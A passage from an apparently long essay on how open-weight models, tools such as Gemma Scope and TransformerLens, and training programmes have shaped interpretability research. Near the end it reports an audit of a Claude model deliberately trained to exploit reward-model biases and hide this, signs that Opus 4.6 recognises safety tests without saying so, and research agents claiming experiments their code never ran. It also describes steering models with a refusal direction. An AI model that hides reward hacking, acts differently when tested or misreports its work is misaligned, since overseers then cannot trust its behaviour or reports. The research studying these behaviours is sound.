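Storage was a further obstacle. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For 8 billion tokens of text, the activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, more than a hundred one-terabyte drives can hold. The team stored the activations because computing them again would have cost at least ten times as much as keeping them for weeks. A university group could have trained a few small autoencoders, but hardly the full set.

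According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, on detecting a model's secret knowledge, and on training safer models. Because Google DeepMind is describing its own product, the later use of one small part of the release is better evidence. Alongside the autoencoders, Lieberum and colleagues included a set of transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model, described in an appendix. Ten months later, the first public circuit-tracing graphs for Gemma depended on those transcoders.

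The second version came out in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, about five times as much as for the first version, and trained tools with more than a trillion parameters in total, many times more than the Gemma 3 models contain. It also adapted the tools to the versions of Gemma 3 trained for chat, which researchers need to study why a chatbot refuses a request or how a user tricked it into complying.

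Much of the extra computation came from cross-layer transcoders, an idea of Anthropic's. An ordinary transcoder covers a single layer, while a cross-layer transcoder also predicts the contribution to every later layer, which suits computations that are spread through the model. The number of connections grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers means about four times as many connections. In the technical paper on *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe ways to reduce the computation, but they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. They write that the quality of outside research with the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to make another.

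Computing power and licence terms can still limit what outsiders do with free downloads. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that people tracing circuits may prefer transcoders with 16,000 features to those with 262,000, because the larger ones give a richer picture but can take a lot of computing power to run, especially on the bigger models. Google released the autoencoders under a licence that lets people reuse them for nearly any purpose, but they are of little use without Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, which have more restrictive terms.

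The published method has been useful even without the released files. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a smaller set of sparse autoencoders for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia chips. (A separate project, Qwen-Scope, covers the same family.) With those chips they covered every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. They didn't have to design a method, but they still had to pay for the training.

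### What the tools do for a newcomer

Someone with Gemma's weights and Google's autoencoders still needs software to connect them. Programs for running language models normally discard the activations after producing the next word. TransformerLens, a free library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, keeps the activations available and lets the user change them while the model runs. A newcomer can record what one attention head does, replace its output as Wang and colleagues did, and see how the answer changes, without first working through the code of each company's model. The library supports most common open-weight model families. For other models, many researchers use NNsight, from the group that runs the National Deep Inference Fabric.

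SAELens does a similar job for autoencoders, letting users load a trained one or train a new one. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for part of Gemma Scope 2, gives a few lines of SAELens code for getting started. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes how learners and method developers can also use SAELens to train small autoencoders on artificial data. Because users put the features into the data themselves, they can check whether the autoencoder found the right ones, which nobody can do with a real language model.

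A visitor to Neuronpedia can type a sentence and see which features activate, without writing any code. By January 2026 the site offered more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features to browse and search, though its staff were still adding labels and displays for some of the models.

Labels matter because nobody can inspect 64 million features by hand. Neuronpedia had been using a method from OpenAI in which a language model labels each feature from the passages where it is most active. One feature was active just before the number 8. Under the old method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers", because it based the label on the words where the feature was active and missed what came next. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a replacement that also shows the labelling model the words that follow, and this produced the label "say 8". The new method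 may miss subtler patterns that extend over longer passages, but outsiders can test this because the code for both methods is public.

Lin reported a record of 100,000 requests a day to Neuronpedia from users' programs in June 2025. That is heavy use, but a single script can send thousands of requests, so the figure doesn't measure how many people used the site or what they learned. Perhaps a better sign of the tools' value is that other projects depend on them. Anthropic's public circuit-tracing library runs on TransformerLens by default, and Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens.

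Larger models had begun to strain this software. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which now runs its own services, from circuit tracing to the natural language autoencoders that describe activations in words. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese open-weight model, it processes over 40 times as much work in the same time as Transformers, the standard free library. In a demonstration on one task, it finished about seven times faster. Interp-engine builds on vLLM, a program companies use to serve models quickly. vLLM normally exposes only one kind of internal activation, while interp-engine exposes 34 and gives them the same names in every model. A researcher who has learned to find something in GPT-2 can therefore look in the corresponding place in Gemma 4. According to Lin, the extra speed lets Neuronpedia host larger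 models and raise its usage limits.

Lin's team compared its program's output with that of other programs on more than 50 models, and found and helped correct several errors in the other programs. Open code let the team run the other tools and report what was wrong. The errors also point to a risk of shared tools. If a popular library returns the wrong activations, every study that relies on it has the same mistake, and two groups that use it may seem to confirm each other's results.

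### Circuit tracing, from Claude to public use

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracing code that Anthropic released in May 2025, two months after it described the method. Both were in the Anthropic Fellows programme, where two Anthropic researchers mentored them. Decode Research connected the code to Neuronpedia.

The program produces an attribution graph, like the one that linked Dallas to Austin. Switching off a feature and rerunning the model shows how much that feature contributes to others, but this takes a separate run for every active feature. Anthropic's method avoids most of this work by simplifying the model for the sentence being analyzed.

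The program runs the sentence once and records which transcoder features are active. It then freezes two things at the values they had in that run: the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep activations within a normal range. With these fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features and from the words themselves. In the notation used earlier for autoencoders, the contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

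*z*ₛ × (*A*ₜ *J* *B*ₛ)

where *z*ₛ is how active *s* is, *B*ₛ is the pattern that *s* writes into the model, *J* is the effect of the frozen model on that pattern along the way, and *A*ₜ is the pattern that *t* responds to. A single backward calculation from *t* gives the contributions of all the earlier features at once.

If the input to a Texas feature in the Dallas sentence added up to 10 (the numbers here are invented), the graph might attribute 7 to Dallas features, 2 to the word "state" and 1 to error. The error is whatever the transcoders fail to copy from the model, and it appears in the graph as separate nodes that nobody can interpret. The program repeats the calculation for other features and for the most likely next words, then removes weak connections so that a person can read the rest. People still group and name the features largely by hand. Hanna and colleagues warn that when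 much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they would miss much of what Wang and colleagues found in the GPT-2 circuit by patching heads in 2022. In that circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Movers attend. An attribution graph could show that information about Mary reached the output, but not why the Name Movers attended to Mary instead of John. Groups including Anthropic's own researchers and OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, have since worked on the problem.

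People took up the public version quickly. By Lin's count, Neuronpedia users made almost 5,000 graphs in about the first two weeks. Researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI uploaded graphs for other models, including GPT-2 small. The library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools had stopped at 2 billion. By January 2026, Hanna and others had extended it to any model that runs in the Transformers library.

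Hanna and colleagues also replicated an Anthropic finding, reported by Lindsey and colleagues, that Claude represents the concept of basketball separately from the language it is writing in. In Gemma-2 2B, the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays" likewise activated one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish. When the team set the Spanish features to minus two times their normal value, the model switched to English and continued, incorrectly, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The experiment supports the idea that small and large models separate language from content, but it is a replication, and three of its four authors give Anthropic as their affiliation. By late 2025 outsiders had a working method and thousands of examples, but Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used circuits to study safety problems such as jailbreaks systematically, and that nobody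 knew how to combine graphs of single sentences into an account of a whole task.

### Which results needed openness

All of these studies required access to a model's internals, so premise 3 is right that a chat window would not have been enough. But researchers could have done most of them with less openness than they had.

| Result | Least access that would have sufficed | What the open release added |
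|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small | Hosted access to activations | A fixed test case that anyone can reuse |
| Pronoun experiment on Pythia | Data, code and checkpoints kept within the training team | A chance for others to repeat or vary it |
| First public circuit graphs for Gemma | Weights and transcoders shared privately with Anthropic's Fellows | Reuse without asking Google |
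| Almost 5,000 user graphs | Hosted access for anyone who visits | Software that others can also run and extend themselves |

Wang and colleagues didn't need to know what text GPT-2 was trained on, and OpenAI could have let them run the same patches on its own servers. The *Pythia* experiments needed much more, including the ability to retrain the model on altered text, but the people who ran them had built the models and would have had that access without publishing anything. Biderman and colleagues note that most earlier research on how models change during training used models that were never public. Full openness allows other people to do such experiments, but the three in their paper don't by themselves show how many have.

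Circuit tracing is a good test of what outsiders can do with only a published method. EleutherAI wrote its own open-source version of the technique at about the same time as Anthropic's Fellows wrote theirs. Outsiders could therefore build the tool from a published description, and Anthropic's code saved them time but wasn't essential. They also didn't need Claude's weights to study other models. If Anthropic had also kept the description private, outsiders would have had to reinvent the method.

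Google's transcoders make the best case for releasing files to people the developer hasn't chosen. Google DeepMind trained one set as an extra for Gemma 2 2B before Anthropic had published circuit tracing, the technique that made them so useful. Hanna and Piotrowski then used them for circuit tracing while working in a programme run by Anthropic, a competitor. A committee deciding in 2024 who should have the files would have had no reason to think of circuit tracing, and might have hesitated to help Anthropic. Google could have agreed to share the files later if Hanna and Piotrowski had known to ask, but the open release let them download the files without asking.

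## How people enter the field, and how much openness explains

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski could download Google's transcoders without asking anyone, but they also had mentors and funding because Anthropic had picked them for its Fellows programme. The first two premises of the argument are that the field needs many more people like them, and that enough of them can come only from outside the laboratories. Testing these premises means finding out how people get from curiosity to a research job, and which steps require public models.

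### From tutorial to job

Many newcomers start with the teaching material from ARENA, a course in technical AI safety skills. Anyone can work through the exercises online, and about 30 people at a time take the course in person in London. In the interpretability week of the January 2026 course, participants learned to use TransformerLens, studied sparse autoencoders and replicated results from well-known papers. The indirect-object task in GPT-2 is now part of the syllabus. Participants' average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10, and they guessed that learning the week's material alone would have taken them 3.2 weeks. Both results are self-reports from people who had just taken the course and enjoyed it. Still, in a part-time course that teaches the same curriculum, 9 of 19 participants put their chance of finishing the material alone at 30% or lower, so free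 exercises are evidently not enough for many people.

The next step is usually a small project, often a replication. While working through ARENA's curriculum, Zach Goldfine repeated an Anthropic study of how models represent emotions, using six open models. Lin and colleagues report that these were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. His software runs on a MacBook. Lin and colleagues list several similar projects. Davide Zani wrote a program that runs common experiments with a single typed command. One such experiment pushes GPT-2 towards "aquatic" and away from "earth" as it completes a sentence about its favourite animal. Melissa Wessel built a page for comparing two features side by side.

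A project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim is closer to full research. OpenAI had released a small model that writes Python code. Most of its weights are fixed at zero, which makes the rest easier to study. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim pick one of the remaining weights at random, set it to zero, and look for the passages where the model's predictions change most. They will count a weight as understood once they can write a short program that correctly predicts when it matters.

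After a project or two, people apply to a mentored programme. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, pairs each fellow with an established researcher for 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows get $1,250 a week for expenses, help with housing, and $2,000 a week for computing. Most can stay for another 6 to 12 months with funding. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that after ten weeks fellows had only begun to build momentum, and many said the extension was often the only time they produced work others could judge.

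The Anthropic Fellows programme lasts four months and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. When it announced the programme, Anthropic wanted every Fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. More than 65% of Fellows have published something from their fellowship.

Some people then take a job and others start a doctorate. Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics, maintained TransformerLens, wrote SAELens, and worked with Neel Nanda as his mentor at MATS. He now heads the UK AI Security Institute's team on model transparency. At MATS, Nina Panickssery wrote a paper on steering Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, by altering its activations, and she then joined Anthropic. MATS chose both stories for a recruiting page, so they are not evidence of what usually happens.

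Newcomers need public artifacts up to and including their first replication, because nobody yet has any reason to trust them with anything private. Goldfine could start because he needed no one's permission, though a hosted service would have served him almost as well if it gave accounts to anyone who asked. Once MATS or Anthropic has selected someone, a developer could in principle grant that person private access, but in practice the programmes keep using public models. Anthropic could offer its Fellows access to Claude's internals but plans for most of them to work without it. According to a posting for the programme, Fellows will mainly use outside infrastructure, such as "open-source models, public APIs".

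### Growth since 2022

Nobody seems to have counted interpretability researchers. The best substitutes are figures from the workshop where many of them present and the programmes that train them. The earlier MATS figures below come from MATS's *Winter 2024*, and the later ones come from an analysis of MATS admissions in summer 2026. The earlier ARENA figure is for its fourth course.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
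|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 143 (2024) | 801 (2026) |
| Fellows in one MATS cohort | 63 (winter 2024) | about 120 (summer 2026) |
| Mentors in one MATS cohort | 20 (winter 2024) | about 100 (summer 2026) |
| Participants in one ARENA course | 33 (fourth course) | 29 (seventh course, 2026) |

The workshop has run three times. The second, in December 2025, received 320 submissions, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put its attendance at over 600. The third received more than twice as many submissions seven months later.

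The number of researchers probably rose by much less than the number of submissions. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and the share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%. One person was first author on six. AI models now make it easy to produce something that looks like a paper. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions without review because the abstracts were incomprehensible or the references badly fabricated.

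MATS has taken on 631 researchers since late 2021, and they have produced more than 220 papers. Anthropic has had more than 200 Fellows since early 2025. These totals cover AI safety as a whole. The only good indication of interpretability's share dates from the winter of 2023–24, when 52% of MATS fellows' presentations featured it, according to MATS.

By MATS's count, 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and more than 35% of Anthropic's past Fellows joined the company full-time. In a 2024 survey of early alumni, MATS classed the work of three as improving AI's capabilities. Two of them were involved in pretraining (the main stage of building a model) at Anthropic.

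ARENA's courses haven't grown. ARENA 5.0 had 28 participants, the next course had 27, and the seventh had 29, although about 370 people applied for that one. MATS had roughly 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. An AI model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, but about 600 people, or five for every place, reached the last stage, where mentors chose among them. Many of these people were applying to do policy or theory, and some had surely applied to other programmes too. Even so, the shortage at this stage seems to be of mentors and funded places, and more downloadable models would not have created places for the other 480.

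### How much of the growth openness caused

The timing of the mechanistic community's growth counts against giving openness most of the credit. Google released the weights of BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and OpenAI released GPT-2 the year after. Language-processing academics were soon studying such models in detail. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that these researchers' first workshop, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which gave the subject its own track in 2020. Open weights were therefore enough to support a sizeable academic field. But they were already available when the mechanistic community began its rapid growth, so their release can't explain why the growth came when it did.

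Saphra and Wiegreffe emphasize people and money in explaining how the field grew. Researchers moved from images to language after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Others came from outside machine learning, persuaded that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. MATS became a key point of entry for these people at a time when students wanted supervisors. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of giving, were looking for people to fund and spent millions on grants.

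Hiring has also drawn people into the field. Goodfire (2025) announced a paid fellowship in San Francisco, partly for engineers moving into interpretability, that could lead to permanent research jobs for the best fellows. Students choosing a specialism can see that such jobs exist. MATS now also runs tracks in policy, biological risk and founding organisations. None of these requires a model's weights, so open models can't explain all of MATS's expansion.

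Former fellows mostly credit MATS with things other than access to models. In the winter of 2023–24, a lack of mentors and collaborators was among the obstacles that shrank most for them. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 32 said MATS had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The sample leans towards people for whom things went well. A bigger problem is that all the respondents already had open models to work on, and people seldom credit something everyone around them has.

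Openness also increased during these years. TransformerLens, Pythia, Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia all appeared between 2022 and 2024, and each made it easier to get started. Better tools probably brought in some people who would otherwise have given up. They also let fellows do more with their grants, since a fellow with $2,000 a week for computing could not have trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Each cause strengthened the effect of the others, so the growth cannot be neatly divided among them. Without open models most outsiders could not have taken part, but the sharp rise in their numbers owes more to the language-model boom, funders and mentors.

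This makes the second premise look weaker than its supporters suggest. Anthropic has trained about a third as many people in under two years as MATS has in nearly five, and it hires many of them. Programmes outside the companies also depend on company staff. All three guest speakers in ARENA's interpretability week came from Google DeepMind. A few laboratories could perhaps train most of the researchers the field needs, but they would still need a way to identify good applicants. Replicating a result on public models is one of the few ways a physicist with no publications can show ability before any laboratory has noticed them.

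### Resistance in universities

Universities could supply far more researchers than any fellowship if academics wanted to work on interpretability. As evidence that many don't, Amodei cited reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on the subject on a pretext. He was writing in April 2025, so the reports were probably about that year's conference. ICML (2026) received about 150 workshop proposals for 2025 and 247 for 2026, and accepted 44 of the latter. A conference that rejects four proposals in five, as ICML did in 2026, can turn down a popular one without any prejudice against its subject. ICML had hosted the first mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced it, called it a "lagging indicator" of academic legitimacy. NeurIPS, another leading conference, accepted the workshop later in 2025,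 and ICML accepted it again in 2026.

ICML 2025 also hosted a workshop on "actionable" interpretability. According to *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science?*, an attendee's account, someone asked the closing panel how to interest other researchers in interpretability, given that they often consider it not that useful. One panellist replied, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone.

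In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts writes that people in the field are used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Some colleagues tell him that AI is engineering and that analysis is overrated. Others object that interpretability hasn't improved any models, which he thinks is factually wrong. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different type of model.

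Potts concedes more on safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyse the model's circuits. Potts wrote this before Anthropic used descriptions of Claude's activations to help trace a fault to its training data, which is nearer to the kind of success he was looking for. His advice for recruiting sceptical colleagues includes moving away from AI safety as the field's main purpose. The focus on safety seems to put off some professors who might supervise young researchers. But moving away from it would hurt the present pipeline, because concern about safety motivates the funders of MATS and ARENA and many of their applicants.

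The split between the older language-processing researchers and the mechanistic community has also caused ill feeling. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, while the older community published at academic conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote its members complaining that the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. One example is activation patching, the general form of the method Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2. Nanda's guide to the field attributed it to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

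Most of this work was free to read, yet each side missed much of what the other had done. Many academics didn't know the mechanistic community existed. Publication therefore did less to bring in outsiders than the argument for openness assumes, at least when they had no reason to look at the forum where the work appeared. The gap has since narrowed. Older researchers have adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because it attracts students and grants, and the 28 full papers in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

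### AI agents as researchers

All of this may matter less if AI agents can do the research, since a laboratory can run a thousand copies of an agent without training any new researchers.

One recent experiment is evidence against AI agents replacing people soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle open-ended questions, which most evaluations leave out. Other teams have sent AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, but reviewers are overstretched and their verdicts depend partly on chance. Kirgis and colleagues instead asked people who had just worked on the same question to judge the agents' work.

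One team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents had six days and a large computing budget, and they did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team points out that agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify.

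Some interpretability work is like this. An agent can test a hundred variations of the sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features and see which one recovers the most. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do research on sparse autoencoders by themselves, using public models and autoencoders that others have trained.

Explaining a feature is also becoming automated. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two parts. In one, an agent proposes several competing explanations of a feature, writes prompts that would tell them apart, checks the activations, and revises. In the other, an agent looks for features worth explaining. It generates sets of prompts, links each prompt to those with the most similar activations, and picks out features that clearly separate one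 group of prompts from another and have a coherent meaning. On models including Google's Gemma-2, the system's explanations were better than those a language model gives in a single attempt.

It is much harder to verify that an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced most of GPT-2's behaviour but still left something out, which they discovered only by looking for the most damaging test they could find. An agent working to finish a task may not look for such a test. Chenhao Tan, in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a model to test an explanation when their code contained no such experiment. He thinks the bottleneck moved in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing and trusting what agents produce. His own system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the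 same results when rerun, and whether its findings hold in new cases. But he says nobody yet has the tools to evaluate agents that evaluate other agents. Interpretability companies have met a similar difficulty. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports, after several months of use, that agents for experiments need different handling from agents for writing software.

The 2026 workshop had the same problem on a larger scale. Its organisers ran an AI-text detector over the submissions and the reviews. Papers flagged as heavily AI-written were accepted much less often than the rest, and over 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The detector assesses only the text, so AI agents may well have run the experiments behind some of the spotlight papers. Using AI to review papers didn't look promising. Among the 24 heavily AI-written papers with both an AI-written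 and a human-written review, recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-written reviews.

For now, agents mean that the field needs fewer people to run experiments and more people who can tell a good result from a bad one. The first premise still holds in that altered form, but the pipeline may not meet this need as well. People have learned to judge circuits partly by tracing them by hand, as ARENA's participants do. A beginner who has an agent do the replication gets a result to show an employer but may gain less of the judgement the employer is looking for.

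Advocates of openness can reply that cheap agents make public models more valuable. An agent, like a person, can't record activations through a chat window, but with a downloaded model it can do every step of the Dallas experiment. Goldfine's software is built for this. The suggested use is to tell the coding agents Claude Code or Codex to replicate a named paper on a named model and submit the results to a shared collection. Someone who couldn't have written the code can now run the experiment on a laptop, and each released model can support many more studies than it could in 2022.

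The reply is right about the quantity of work. The rise in single-author papers fits it, since one person with an agent can now do what used to take a small team, but those papers also read as more AI-written than average and may include much of the work that reviewers struggled to understand. Neuronpedia's staff want to compare replications made with Goldfine's software against careful manual ones before anyone relies on them. The reply also changes the argument for open models from the need for more users, as in the first premise, to how much more each user can do with them. If a few hundred people with good judgement and plenty of agents could do most of the work, the field would still need models whose internals they can access, but would have less need to recruit thousands of newcomers whom nobody can identify in advance.

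## Whether work on small open models carries over to frontier models

The fourth premise is that what outsiders learn from small models carries over to frontier models. Zach Goldfine's replications used models of up to 9 billion parameters, about the largest size used in most public work. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) notes that most circuit research concerns models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest open-weight model released by July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

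A finding, a method or a skill could carry over from a small model to a frontier model. A finding carries over if it is also true of the larger model. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by discarding the name that occurs twice, and this carries over if Claude does the same. A method carries over if it gives correct explanations of the larger model, even if those explanations differ. Path patching would carry over if it correctly showed that Claude picks the name in some other way. A skill carries over if practice on the small model makes a researcher better at studying the large one. Someone who has switched off GPT-2 small's main attention heads for this task and watched backup heads take over will know to look for backups in Claude.

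The argument for openness can hold even if findings about small open models don't carry over to frontier models. Suppose nothing researchers have discovered about GPT-2 or Gemma is true of Claude. If path patching still works on Claude, outsiders who improve it are helping to explain Claude, and if people who learned on GPT-2 do good work at Anthropic, work on GPT-2 has helped to train researchers. But outsiders could not explain Claude by studying other models, and would depend on people with access to Claude to apply their methods.

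### Findings

Whether a finding carries over depends partly on how precisely it is stated. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies attention heads that focus on the previous token, comparing copies of four Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters) trained from different random starting points. The heads developed in much the same way in every copy, but their position in the model was less consistent. Someone who had studied one copy could therefore predict that another would have such heads, but not exactly where. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak of attention to the previous token.

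Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested a much wider range of sizes, with 11 models from five families and 1 to 72 billion parameters. In many chat models, subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests too. The researchers computed the direction in one model and translated it for another. To do so, they gave both models the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They then compared the translated direction with the second model's own:

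recovery = (refusals with the translated direction − refusals with none) ÷ (refusals with the model's own direction − refusals with none)

A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%, so the translated direction worked as well as the native one. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size made little difference, since a direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters steered one with 70 billion with 101% recovery. But a map fitted only on mathematics problems recovered 2%. A linear map is reliable only for the kinds of text used to fit it. Armstrong and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to map one model onto another failed.

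This is good evidence that models of very different sizes represent refusal in corresponding ways. It doesn't show that they refuse through the same steps, because the experiment concerns single directions and not circuits. Fitting the map also requires the second model's activations, so an outsider can't use it to transfer a direction from Llama to Claude.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives less reason to think the steps carry over. It scores how similarly models arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1, and reports 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper concludes that findings about how models process input should generalise, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. Low overall similarity doesn't rule out a match in a particular direction, so Armstrong and colleagues could still be right about refusal.

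The same paper also found that in the older attention design, which GPT-2 uses, intervening on the most influential single head changed the answer in 43% to 63% of cases. In a newer design, where groups of heads share part of their computation, it did so in 20% of cases. Most published circuit work studies models with the older design. A researcher looking for Name Movers in a newer model might find the task spread over more heads, even if the model also discards the repeated name.

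Methods can carry over even when the components differ. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes running one circuit-finding procedure on six model families, from GPT-2 small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2, without model-specific tuning. Each run took between 86 seconds and about six minutes. But all six models are small, and a procedure can run without trouble and still give an incomplete circuit. The best evidence about much larger models comes from companies studying their own models.

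### What companies found in closed models

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that sparse autoencoders could work on a commercial model, which was still an open question in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on activations from text. Some responded both to examples of something and to abstract discussion of it. Changing the strength of features also changed what Claude wrote. The researchers all worked at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could have done the experiment.

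Two years later Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation *h′*. If *h′* is close to *h*, the description must have preserved much of the information in *h*. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

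FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from *h* to *h′*) ÷ (average squared distance from *h* to the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense because they have never received an activation in place of a word. So the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write short analyses, for many passages, of what a language model would need to keep track of where each passage stops. Training both copies on these analyses gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to reconstruct activations from them more accurately. The finished NLAs had an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

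A description can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the initial training, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The finished NLAs also invent details, such as quotations that don't appear in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specific claims, especially when the themes recurred across several tokens. They checked important conclusions with other methods.

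They tested the NLAs in an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its training text included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, including sparse autoencoders.

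The improvement is large, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. NLAs also did not help when agents could search the text from the first stage of training, because the agents then found the fictitious study almost immediately. An outside auditor would seldom have that text for a commercial model, so the test without it is probably more relevant.

NLAs also helped Anthropic examine whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the NLA descriptions referred to an evaluation in 16% of transcripts, though Claude never mentioned one in its own text. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% in a sample of real conversations. The team counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens produced such a description. It warns that the percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure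 how strongly the model suspects a test.

These results are the best argument that progress doesn't need open models. Anthropic's staff developed the techniques, applied them to the models people use, and learned things they couldn't have learned by studying Gemma. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. Its training data contained prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. An open model trained on different data wouldn't have had that fault, however large it was.

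Even between models from the same company, a finding can carry over only in part. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a rhyme such as "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same planning in Opus 4.6. They edited a description of Opus's activations to replace "rabbit" with "mouse" and steered the model with the resulting change in activations, but this worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku but had no effect in Opus. They suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, which would mean that the general finding carried over from Haiku but the location of the plan did not.

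### Where the methods and the people came from

Researchers outside the companies with closed models could also have discovered sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to decades of work on sparse coding, including neuroscience research from the 1990s. Several groups then applied the idea to language models in parallel. Hoagy Cunningham was first author of one group's paper and later co-authored the Claude 3 Sonnet study.

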